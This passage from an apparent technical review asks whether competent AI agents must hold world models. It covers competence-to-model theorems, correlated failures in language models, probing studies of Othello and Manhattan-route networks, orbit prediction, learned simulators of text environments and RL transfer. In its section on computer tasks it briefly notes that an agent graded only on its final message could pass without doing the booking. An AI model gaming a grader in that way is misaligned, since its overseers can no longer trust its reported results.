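These agents didn't meet that condition. At every depth and every length of record, they failed some goals completely (δ = 1). The average errors in the recovered probabilities were nevertheless these:

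| Steps in the agent's record | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Agents that kept their average failure rate to 0.04 at greater depths also yielded more accurate models. The models' error fell in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the original theorem would predict for an agent that met its conditions.

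Beyond a depth of about 200, the errors stop falling, probably because what the agents learned was itself inaccurate. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations is typically off by about 0.03, which is the error left in the bottom row. The method therefore seems to have recovered nearly everything these agents learned, including their mistakes.

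An agent with a good model can still fail a goal almost completely. Suppose the machine starts 48% of the time and the robot's estimate is 52%. Given a choice between aiming for 50 starts in a row and 50 misses in a row, the robot will choose the starts, which are about 55 times less likely. That gives a δ of 0.98, although the estimate is off by only 0.04. Even the better choice would succeed only about six times in 10¹⁵, so nobody could measure this failure by letting the robot try. They would have to calculate it from the true probabilities.

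The failures in this experiment were therefore fairly harmless, since they were small errors magnified by depth. A language model can also fail because it misread the request or because the situation is new to it. The researchers also built the agents with explicit models. The experiment shows that one can recover such a model despite some total failures. It doesn't show that every agent with a low average failure rate has one, which would take a proof.

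### What a low average failure rate guarantees

Nayebi gives such a proof, and it also covers agents that choose at random. It starts from a single bet. Suppose one option succeeds with probability ½ + m and the other with probability ½ − m, where m is the margin. If the agent takes the worse option with probability w, its failure rate on this bet is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

In the ten-press example, the robot's chances at k = 1 were 0.15 with the bell and 0.85 with the lamp, so the margin is 0.35. If its failure rate on this bet is at most 0.05, it can ring the bell at most 6% of the time. At k = 2, where the chances were 0.38 and 0.62, it can ring the bell up to 13% of the time. On a bet of 0.49 against 0.51, it could choose the worse option every time and still have a failure rate of only 0.04. A low failure rate therefore restricts an agent's choices only on bets that aren't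 close.

Nayebi picks a margin γ, ignores what the agent does on bets closer than γ, and limits the errors on the rest. This works because close bets are rare. Over many presses, the number of starts stays near its average, so only values of k near that average give a close bet. To get an estimate, the outsider adds up the robot's probability of flashing the lamp over all values of k, subtracts a half and divides by the number of presses. A robot that made the better bet 90% of the time at every k would flash the lamp with probability 0.9 at three values of k and 0.1 at the other eight. The sum is 3.5 and the estimate is 0.3, which happens to be exactly right.

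Let N be the number of tries in each goal, so that the goal's depth is 2N + 1, and let δ̄ be the average failure rate. The average error over all transitions is then at most

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\bar\delta}{c} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}, \quad c = \frac{4\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. For an agent with δ̄ = 0.05, the first two terms add up to about 0.25 (0.17 + 0.075) at 100 tries and 0.16 at 400. Based on the steps of the proof, the last term is about 0.04 at 100 tries and 0.01 at 400.

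Longer goals shrink the first and last terms but not the 0.075. A larger γ reduces that middle term but increases t, and because c is always less than 1, the guarantee can never fall below δ̄. This limit comes from using an average. If the agent's failures all concern a few transitions, we learn nothing more about those transitions by making the goals longer.

The limit has no such floor when the agent must be competent on every goal. For an agent that may randomise but has a failure rate of at most 0.05 on each goal, Cifuentes proves a limit of 0.08 at 100 tries and 0.03 at 400, and it keeps falling towards zero as the number of tries grows.

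Nayebi's average also covers only the either-or goals in the proof, weighted equally, rather than being an average over what users ask for or developers train on. Suppose these either-or goals made up 10% of an agent's work. An average failure rate of 0.05 over all its work would then allow a failure rate of 0.5 on those goals. If they made up none of its work, the overall average would imply nothing about them. So Nayebi's theorem doesn't require an agent to succeed at every goal, but we still need to test the agent on goals that depend on the right facts.

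### When a fixed habit does well on average

Whether an average error of 0.16 is moderate depends on the error someone would make knowing nothing about the environment. After any action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states they average 0.05. Guessing zero for every transition would therefore give an average error of 0.05, and with δ̄ = 0.05 Nayebi's guarantee can't improve on that.

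An agent can benefit from the same fact. Most of the goals in the proof concern transitions that never or hardly ever happen, so "at most k times" is usually the right bet. A robot that rings the bell whatever the goal would have an average failure rate of no more than about 0.05 with 20 states and about 0.001 with 1,000 states. Like the shut valve, it does well because the same answer is right for most of the goals.

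The theorem's limit still holds for this robot. But in a large environment, δ̄ has to be extremely small before the limit is informative, unless the goals concentrate on transitions whose outcomes are uncertain. Nayebi recognises this danger in a later part of the paper, on hidden states, where the proof assumes that the right answer is a clear "yes" for a fair share of the bets and a clear "no" for another fair share.

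This objection probably doesn't undermine the 2025 experiment. Its errors are about the size you would expect if the averages cover only possible results. Each action has at most five of these, so their probabilities average at least 0.2. An error of 0.03 is therefore small, and an error of 0.155 is not much better than guessing zero for every probability.

If restarting the server fixes 90% of the faults in a benchmark, an agent that always restarts it will score 90%, so its score isn't evidence that it can tell one fault from another.

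### Partial models and independent failures

Few uses of a language model require it to predict every transition of a computer. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a result about models that cover only the useful part of an environment. They define that part using affordances, which are combinations of state and action in which the action does what the agent intends. For example, a gripper can pick up a block when it is next to the block and nothing is on top of it, but not from across the room. The theorem covers tasks that a person could state in words, such as moving the red block from one place to another, and treats them as sequences of sub-goals.

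Their definition of competence lies between the worst case and the average. On a randomly drawn task, the agent's regret may exceed some limit ζ, but only with probability q or less. They then show that, for every transition the agent can make use of,

$$P(\text{error} \ge \varphi + \varepsilon) \le \frac{\rho^{N\varepsilon}}{1-\rho}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1+\zeta}{N(1-\zeta)}}, \quad \rho = 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

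Suppose the agent's regret exceeds 0.2 on at most 5% of tasks. At 100 tries, φ is 0.06, and the chance of an error above 0.11 is at most 3%. Here is how that compares with the other two guarantees (leaving out Nayebi's last term):

| What the agent must achieve | What the limit covers | 100 tries | 400 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of at most 0.05 on every goal | Every transition | 0.08 | 0.03 |
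| Average failure rate of at most 0.05 | The average over all transitions | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Regret above 0.2 on at most 5% of tasks, independently | Each usable transition, with a probability of at least 97% | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Khetarpal and colleagues' guarantee is nearly as strong as the worst-case one, even though their agent can fail a twentieth of its tasks completely. The guarantee is this strong because they assume that whether the agent exceeds the limit on one task is independent of how it performs on any other.

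The proof uses this assumption when it combines the agent's bets. As k rises, a good agent switches once from the lamp to the bell. An agent that sometimes fails will give a few wrong answers on either side of that switch, so the outsider looks for the switching point that best fits all the answers. If the wrong answers are scattered at random, the right answers around them outnumber them and determine the best fit.

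Now suppose a robot believes the machine starts 50% of the time when it actually starts 30% of the time. With 100 presses, the robot makes the wrong bet at every k from 30 to 49 and the right bet at every other k. The best-fitting switch is at 50, so the outsider gets an estimate of 0.5. These errors all raise the estimate, whereas errors at a random fifth of the values of k would have changed it little.

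If a quarter of the usable transitions in an environment are like this one and the robot is right about the rest, its regret exceeds 0.2 on just under 5% of the goals, as before. The chance of an error as large as 0.2 is then one in four, whereas the theorem would put it below one in 50,000 if failures were independent.

I would expect this to be the normal case, because a false belief about a transition affects every goal that depends on it.

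Failures that come from the same false belief are not independent, so assuming independence largely rules out the kind of agent that the theorem is meant to exclude.

### Whether a language model's failures are independent

The best direct evidence concerns failures within a single task. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 600 office and computing tasks in which other agents' reports contradict the evidence. In one example, an agent relying on old data reports that a software release has succeeded, while the live dashboard shows failing health checks. The model has to find out which is right and act on it, for instance by undoing the release.

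Tasks have about 5.5 required checks on average. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, satisfied 67% of the checks in an average task and passed every check in 28.7% of tasks. If the checks failed independently, it would have passed only about 11% of tasks, or somewhat more because some tasks have fewer checks. Its failures must therefore cluster in the same tasks. In their own comparison, Lai and colleagues found this clustering in 12 of the 15 models.

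That is unsurprising, since a model that relies on the old report will get everything that follows from it wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ordinary text, where most of a language model's mistakes have no further effect, but the text that follows a mistake at a key point tends to be consistent with it.

In the same tasks, though, success at finding the visual evidence was almost uncorrelated (0.02) with success at resolving the conflict. The failures seem to cluster around particular facts or skills, and a model can lack one skill but have another.

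Evidence across separate tasks is less direct. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studies rough numerical estimates. When one model answers the same question several times, its answers scatter independently around their average, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But that average is often wrong, and different models err in the same direction on the same questions, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.83. Errors in the answer key explain only a little of this. Averaging repeated answers therefore removes the random scatter but not the shared error.

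*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models tend to make the same errors, and that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones. According to *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), the way models' overall scores scale also implies that their success rate is close to zero on many problems. If failures were pure chance, different models wouldn't share them, and they wouldn't cluster on particular problems.

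Testing the independence assumption directly would require offering one model a series of bets about one transition, which none of these studies does. Still, they all suggest that the assumption is wrong for language models, and Khetarpal and colleagues' guarantee shouldn't be applied to one without such a test. Nayebi's theorem doesn't need independence, but its guarantee is weaker, because an outsider could recover most transitions well and a few very badly without knowing which were which.

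### When the agent can't see everything

All the guarantees so far assume that the agent sees the full state, but in real work it seldom does. A software agent sees what the terminal prints, but not what other programs are doing to the same files or what a colleague decided an hour ago. Richens and colleagues left open what an agent would have to learn about such hidden facts.

Cifuentes proves that the worst-case result holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. In complete darkness, for example, the maintenance robot can still carry out either bet by acting at random, though it may never find out whether it won. But to choose well between the bell and the lamp, it has to know how often the button works.

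This depends on a judge who can see the true state, because the goals refer to that state. Cifuentes points out that goals could instead refer to what the agent observes. If they did, every policy would do equally well in complete darkness, and an agent that knew nothing about the button could be optimal. Between these extremes, it is still an open question which transitions an outsider could recover.

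Nayebi takes the second route and defines everything by observations. In each test, the agent bets on whether a given set of observations will follow a series of actions. If the average failure rate is 0.05 and half of the bets have a margin of at least 0.25, the agent makes the worse bet on at most 15% of that half. It must therefore be able to predict most of the clear cases.

An agent can choose the best bet without knowing how likely each outcome is. Suppose it can't yet see whether a server is up, and the chance that it is up is 0.6 at one company and 0.9 at another. The best bet is "up" at both, so the agent's bets don't reveal which probability it is using. Nayebi proves this with a small environment of four hidden states.

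To recover the probability, the outsider has to offer the agent a choice between the test and a lottery with known odds. For example, the agent could choose between winning if the server is up and winning if a wheel stops on red, which happens 70% of the time. The outsider can infer the agent's probability from the odds at which it switches from the server to the wheel. With K different lotteries, the average squared error is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is the average failure rate. With ten lotteries and δ̄ = 0.05, the typical error could be as large as 0.32. Reducing that to 0.11 would require δ̄ = 0.005.

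### What the agent has to remember

When part of the state is hidden, an agent often has to rely on what happened earlier. For example, a payment page may look the same whether or not the agent has already paid. The agent should press the button if it hasn't paid, but if it has, pressing it again charges the customer twice. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two cases must get at least one of them wrong.

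Nayebi turns this into a lower bound on average regret. Suppose an agent merges pairs of histories that call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.25, and such cases make up a fifth of its evaluation. Its average failure rate is then at least 0.067, so an agent with a lower rate must distinguish more of these pairs. If such cases make up only 1% of the evaluation, the minimum is 0.003, so an agent with an average failure rate as low as 0.05 could still confuse paid with unpaid every time.

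*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* proves a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which version of an environment it is in. If two versions need different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have a different memory in each when it reaches that state. This result also assumes worst-case competence, since the agent has to do well in every version and at every goal.

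In the accompanying experiment, small networks moved down a corridor to a fork and had to reach either the upper or the lower end. In one of the two versions of the task, the "up" and "down" controls were swapped, and the networks weren't given this information. Guessing would have succeeded half the time. A network without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because its training on the two versions was contradictory and it often wavered at the fork. Networks with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time.

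The networks had to choose an arm when they first reached the fork, before they had anything to remember. At that point, a simple readout of their internal state identified the version no better than chance. After they had tried one arm and come back, the readout was right at least 97% of the time for the networks with memory.

Remembering which version one is in takes a single bit and isn't a model of the environment. The paper's second theorem therefore assumes a memory good enough to predict the value of many small test goals, such as ending up one cell higher after the next move. An outsider can then decode the local transition probabilities from that memory. In the experiment's best case, 46% of predictions at the fork were wrong without the memory and 17% were wrong with it.

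A language model usually has the necessary record in its input. But the model may overlook part of it, or the record may grow too long and the software around the model may replace it with a summary. If the summary leaves out "already paid", a history with the payment looks the same as one without it, and these are the histories that Nayebi's result is about. Current models do have trouble with the last steps of a task. Even the strongest models that Lai and colleagues tested failed more than 58% of closing actions, often by not releasing a file lock or not handing a task over.

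### Which environment the competence concerns

A theorem that derives a model from an agent's competence shows that the agent has a model of whatever environment it was competent in. For a language model, that environment could be the text, the computer it operates or the physical world.

If the environment is the text, the state is everything written so far and each action adds a token. The transitions are trivial, since the chosen token always appears. The theorem on many goals requires that the model be able to return to earlier states, but it can't, because the text only grows. Transitions become nontrivial when something else, such as a user or a terminal, adds text, and what it adds depends on the world outside the text.

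In computer tasks, what the goal refers to depends on what the checker reads. If a program inspects the mock airline's database, the goal refers to the true state, and an agent that reliably succeeds has to know how its actions change the database. The goal refers only to text if a grader reads just the agent's final message, so an agent could do well by learning which messages pass, without booking anything. Lai and colleagues avoid this by grading the final files and a log of the changes the agent made.

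Even a perfect record on the mock site is direct evidence only about the mock site. If the probabilities of the real site's responses differ from the mock site's by at most 0.1, a model whose estimates are within 0.05 of the mock site's probabilities is within 0.15 of the real site's. We can't calculate a similar bound for things the mock site leaves out. It doesn't simulate the flights themselves, so an agent can pass every test without being able to predict how often passengers miss a 40-minute connection.

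The agent may know that anyway, from the text it trained on. Khetarpal and colleagues tested a text-trained language model's knowledge of physical objects by having it predict what would happen to blocks on a simulated table. A planner used these predictions to search for moves that would bring the blocks close together. With three blocks and four searches, the planner never found a rewarding state and didn't finish within ten steps. When the language model first listed the sensible moves, using handwritten rules such as "a block is movable only if nothing is on top of it", the planner finished in five steps on average. With a correct list from a program, it needed two.

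So the language model's knowledge of blocks helped only after people had narrowed down where to apply it. The test had only four runs of each method, and the table was simulated. To show competence in the physical world, someone would have to score the agent on where real blocks end up, or on whether the traveller arrives.

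## What text predictors know when conditions change

Before reinforcement learning, a model has only predicted records of what others did, so how it handles a change depends on what it learned from those records. Richens and Everitt's theorem about changing conditions requires good decisions after the change, without retraining. Tests of predictors often measure something easier, such as whether a network keeps track of the current state. Most of these tests use small networks and artificial worlds, so that researchers know the true rules and can compare them with what the network learned.

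### The board inside an Othello network

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on records of Othello, a board game in which players trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own and flip them. The network received only lists of moves, such as "E3", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

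To check that the network hadn't memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened on square C5. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% when the same method was used on an untrained network.

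A probe can find information that the network doesn't use to make predictions, so the researchers also edited the network's internal activity. For example, they changed it until the probe's output for the disc on E6 switched from white to black. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

The probe in these experiments was nonlinear. A simpler, linear probe got more than 20% of squares wrong, but *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that later researchers found a closely related representation of the board that is linear. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

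These results are good evidence that the network's predictions depend on an internal board. To update that board, the network must work out which discs each move flips, and researchers disagree about how general its method is. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that found "bags of heuristics" inside an Othello network instead of a coherent world model. One such heuristic might be that you can play on an empty B4 if C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one of yours. The network may have a separate rule like this for each line on the board, whereas a person applies one rule to every line.

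A long list of correct local rules would still count as a world model under the theorems, because any accurate table of transitions does. But the network has to learn each rule separately, from examples of that rule, so it may get some of them wrong in positions that rarely occur.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether learning Othello helped networks with a new task that depended on the board. They gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, retrained networks on a few examples, and checked whether games that led to the same board got the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70, and one that had not learned it scored 0.71. The trained networks also tended to give two different boards the same label if both allowed the same next moves. A network that only has to name a legal move doesn't need to tell such boards apart.

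None of this bears directly on the shift theorem. As *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out, the Othello network was trained on random legal moves, whereas AlphaZero was trained to win. The Othello network therefore makes no decisions that could be good or bad. Editing a disc also changes only the position the network is working from, not the rules of the game.

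### Street routes and forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a task closer to pursuing a goal. They generated routes through Manhattan from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each record listed the start, the destination and then the turns as compass directions. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on near-shortest routes (as if traffic varied), and a third on random walks.

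All three did well on new pairs of places. At least 96% of their routes were valid, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table shows what percentage of routes were still valid:

| Training routes | No detours | Detour at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
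| Shortest | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-shortest | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

Judging by the size of the training set, the shortest routes average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of them would include at least one detour. About a third of the routes failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any route fail.

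The network trained on random walks probably did better because random walks include wrong turns of every kind, while efficient routes never show what happens after one. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since the near-shortest set had ten times as many routes as the shortest set and its network did slightly worse. The researchers found the same pattern in Othello. When they forced unexpected moves, a network trained on random games still played almost perfectly legal games, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

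This experiment bears on the shift theorem because the network has a destination and the researchers check its route. A detour moves the taxi without changing the map, so it resembles an intervention on the taxi's position. The theorem also requires good decisions when someone changes the streets, for instance by reversing a one-way street and telling the driver. Vafa and colleagues didn't test that, but the two networks trained on efficient routes fail even the easier detour test, so they lack the competence the theorem assumes.

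### A good map that the network uses badly

The network trained on random walks is a harder case. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, the map had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

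Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found a largely accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time. They also edited this activity to move the taxi to a different intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn from the new intersection, which it never did without the edit.

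The evidence about streets is somewhat weaker. The researchers activated the code for one intersection, supplied a turn, and looked at which other intersection's code grew most. This was the correct intersection for 77% of streets.

They trace the network's failures to the way it stores the map. The codes for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's internal activity, so they overlap. When a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination, the signal for its true location becomes much weaker. Another intersection's code can then become the strongest, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. These conditions held for 0.1% of positions in training, compared with 5.4% in a test with more distant destinations.

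If this explanation is right, strengthening the correct signal should help, and it did. On the test with distant destinations, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On a detour test, in which the researchers forced the legal turn that the network rated least likely about three-quarters of the time, the share of rides that reached their destination rose from 63% to 72%. More than a quarter of those rides still failed, so a weak position signal may not be the only problem.

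This network is therefore a real example of an agent with a good model that still lacks competence, like a driver who knows the map but loses track of where they are.

The networks trained on efficient routes also seem to lack the map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in one network and 17% in the other.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, they argue that ordinary training doesn't force a transformer to keep a compact summary of the current situation, because it can look back at any earlier token. When Beckmann and colleagues tried this method on random walks with a smaller network, the share of streets they could recover rose from 82% to 95%, but success on the detour test only rose from 77.5% to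 78.5%.

Predicting several tokens ahead can even do harm. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. When the model also had to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened a link from A to D because C and D both lead to E, although neither route contains that link. Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the choice of training data matters most, which fits the large gap between training on random walks and training on efficient routes.

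### Orbits without the law of gravity

In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, each recorded as a sequence of positions. For new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

The researchers then retrained the network on a few correct examples to give the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had been using forces to predict orbits should have learned this easily, but its answers were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its answers, they got a different one for each of five sets of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, whereas in Newton's law it is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The same search found Newton's law in the answers of a comparison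 model given the true masses, positions and velocities.

A network can predict undisturbed orbits without having learned Newton's law of gravity. Kepler did so by describing them as ellipses. The law matters when something changes. If the sun suddenly lost half its mass, then by that law a planet on a circular orbit would drift away and never return. A network that had only learned to continue ellipses would predict that the planet would stay on the same orbit.

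Vafa and colleagues measured what their orbit predictor learned from retraining, not how it handled a change like that. The shift theorem doesn't allow retraining, and an orbit predictor makes no decisions. Their result is a good reason to expect trouble under shifts, but it doesn't show that such trouble occurs.

The failure also depends on how the network represents coordinates. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so it had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It only partly learned this. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up.

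They then varied how many past positions the network received. With a long history, it fitted ellipses, but with only the most recent positions, it developed a representation of Newton's forces. Two recent positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but they aren't enough to fit an ellipse without knowing how gravity acts.

Prediction alone can therefore lead a network to the right law. But both methods fit the same undisturbed orbits, so low loss on those orbits doesn't show which one a network has learned. The remedy would also be hard to apply to a language model, which needs its long history to follow a conversation or a piece of code.

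### Predicting what happens in text environments

Language models start with far more background knowledge than these small networks. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can predict the results of actions in five text-only simulated environments. If an agent types "open the fridge", for example, the model has to predict the environment's reply.

The researchers took two language models that had only been pretrained, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and trained them further on records of actions and their results. For each of four environments, they used at least 40,000 records of GPT-4o attempting tasks. For the fifth, a collection of software tools, they used a public set of 160,000 single exchanges. This training was still prediction, but it gave the models direct experience of these environments that ordinary text wouldn't provide.

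They tested long sequences by letting other AI agents carry out whole tasks inside the model's imitation of the environment, then repeating the same actions in the real one. The last column compares the agents' average success after this replay with their success when they worked in the real environment from the start. The results are for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Environment | Next reply exactly right | Replayed success as a share of normal success |
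|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 96% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 91% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 92% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 67% |
| StableToolBench (software tools) | 48.9% | not tested |

The score of 70.6% for TextWorld understates the model's performance, because several wordings can describe the same situation. The weaker replay result for WebShop reflects a real difficulty, since the model has to make up the shop's search results. GPT-4o's result rose from 56% to nearly 100% when its sessions started with real search results.

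Commercial language models without the extra training did much worse. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, got 77% of replies right in ALFWorld and 73% in SciWorld after seeing three examples. Its training included more than pretraining, and newer models may do better.

Two of the tests involved new conditions in ALFWorld, where the researchers changed the layout of the rooms and introduced new types of room. Agents' success rates in the model's imitation stayed close to those in the real environment, the most encouraging of these results for the shift theorem. The model received a full description of each starting situation, much as the theorem's agent learns what has changed, and moving objects is one of the interventions that Richens and Everitt allow.

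The other test used agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o. Weaker agents do more things that GPT-4o wouldn't, so the model's training data had fewer examples of what follows. In SciWorld, GPT-4o-mini's replay figure was 49% with a model trained on 4,000 of GPT-4o's attempts, and 81% with a model trained on the same number of attempts from four different agents. GPT-4o-mini rarely succeeds at these tasks, so successful replays rose only from about 6% to 10%. Still, the result is consistent with the taxi routes, where varied behaviour in the records also helped.

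The predictions can improve decisions too. In WebShop, buying the wrong item ends the task, so Li and colleagues had agents simulate each purchase and buy only if the model predicted success. With up to four such checks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 65%, though more checks didn't always help.

In all these tests, however, actions kept their usual effects. The shift theorem would also require the model to cope with changed effects, such as a fridge rewired to heat food. If told about the rewiring, a model that had learned how kitchens work could predict hot food, while one that had learned only that food comes out of fridges cold would still predict cold food. Li and colleagues' tests can't distinguish between these two models.

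### Learning about interventions from text

The doctor's records in an earlier example couldn't show whether infections cause ulcers or ulcers let infections in. A language model trained only on such records would have the same problem, but text also contains direct statements about causes, and reports of trials in which researchers gave a drug to some patients but not others. A model could learn from these what the drug does, even though it never treats anybody.

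Zečević and colleagues (*Causal Parrots*, 2023) doubt that this amounts to causal reasoning. They argue that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it may be repeating a causal fact from its training text. Such a model could answer correctly that a drug prevents ulcers without being able to work out a new drug's effect from data.

Repeated facts can still support the good decisions the shift theorem requires. A doctor who has memorised a textbook can treat patients well on every ward the textbook covers. The objection is stronger in settings nobody has written about, such as a company's private booking system, where an agent has to work out cause and effect for itself.

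Models may also be able to learn from text how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks only to imitate an expert that first experimented on a system and then used what it had found to reach a goal. When the networks could act on new systems, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in their training. A reader can learn a similar method from a troubleshooting thread. If someone in the thread swaps one cable at a time until the connection works, the reader can do the same in a building with different wiring.

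This kind of record includes what the expert discovered as well as what it did. That avoids the problem with the slot machines, where the expert already knew which machine was best but that knowledge was missing from the record. But the method works only if the model can experiment, and it's of little use when a first mistake can't be undone.

More recent work shows that records of actions can teach a network what each action requires and changes. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of random actions from five standard planning problems. Some sequences included an action that was impossible at that point, such as walking through a shut door, and the networks had to learn which actions were possible without ever seeing a description of the state.

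The researchers extracted each action's requirements and effects from the trained networks. An ordinary planning program could then use them to reach new goals from new starting points. The form of attention, the mechanism that uses information from earlier tokens, also mattered. Whether a door is open depends on the last action that opened or shut it. Transformers with the usual form of attention did poorly on long sequences, and a form that favours the most recent relevant action worked much better.

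In that study, the planning program made the decisions and the networks supplied only the knowledge. Richens and Everitt prove that this division of labor can work when conditions change, because an accurate causal model is enough to calculate good decisions after an intervention, and small errors in the model cause only small losses. Without a planning program, a language model would have to calculate those decisions itself.

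## Whether reinforcement learning carries over to new goals and environments

Researchers have trained agents in some environments and scored them in others to test how far the benefit of reinforcement learning extends beyond the tasks a model practises. Most of these experiments use models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading ones, so they are better evidence about this kind of training than about what the strongest agents can now do.

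### Training in one environment and working in another

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each in a different environment. These were an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a game about crafting items, the household tasks of ALFWorld, and a grid world. They then scored every copy in all five, out of 100:

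| Trained in | Shop | Search | Crafting | Household | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 29 | 31 | 34 | 27 | 67 |
| Shop | 87 | 33 | 41 | 24 | 79 |
| Search | 47 | 46 | 35 | 17 | 80 |
| Crafting | 38 | 32 | 81 | 32 | 78 |
| Household | 34 | 30 | 36 | 92 | 73 |
| Grid world | 10 | 29 | 39 | 28 | 89 |

On average, a copy gained 41 points in the environment it had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Of the 20 scores in new environments, 15 rose, but only four rose by more than ten points.

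Training on search tasks raised the shop score from 29 to 47. The shop also has a search bar, and the untrained model tended to paste the whole request into it. Training in the grid world lowered the shop score to 10, because the agent had come to depend on the grid world's list of allowed actions at every step, which the shop doesn't provide. Like the booking agent that always types the day first, it failed because it relied on a habit that had worked everywhere it trained.

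Adding a second training environment didn't fix this. The copy trained on crafting scored 38 in the shop, but a copy trained on crafting and then in the grid world scored only 23. The order of training also mattered. A copy trained in the grid world and then on search scored 16 points higher at crafting than one trained in the reverse order.

Models did much better on new tasks in a familiar environment. Xi and colleagues split each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained model succeeded. Training only on the easy shopping tasks raised the score on the hard ones from 17 to 78, nearly as high as the 81 reached by training on the hard tasks themselves. In the household environment, the same experiment raised it from 21 to 90.

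The theorem on many goals assumes a fixed environment, so it requires this second kind of transfer. But every task in the shop is to buy something that fits a description, so an agent could do all of them well without knowing what happens to an order when the payment fails.

### Whether more environments help

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the number of training environments and held almost everything else constant. They wrote 400 environments, small programs that each generate one kind of problem, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and check the answers. They set 50 aside for testing and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the rest. All four models did better on the 50 test environments when trained on more environments.

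The amount of data can't explain this, since a single program can generate unlimited problems. Variety also helped a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on 136,000 problems. Another 1,100 GPU-hours on all 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks by 3.4 percentage points, while 3,600 more on the old problems raised it by 0.5.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) reports a similar result for code. Training on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds improved a model's performance in mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems did.

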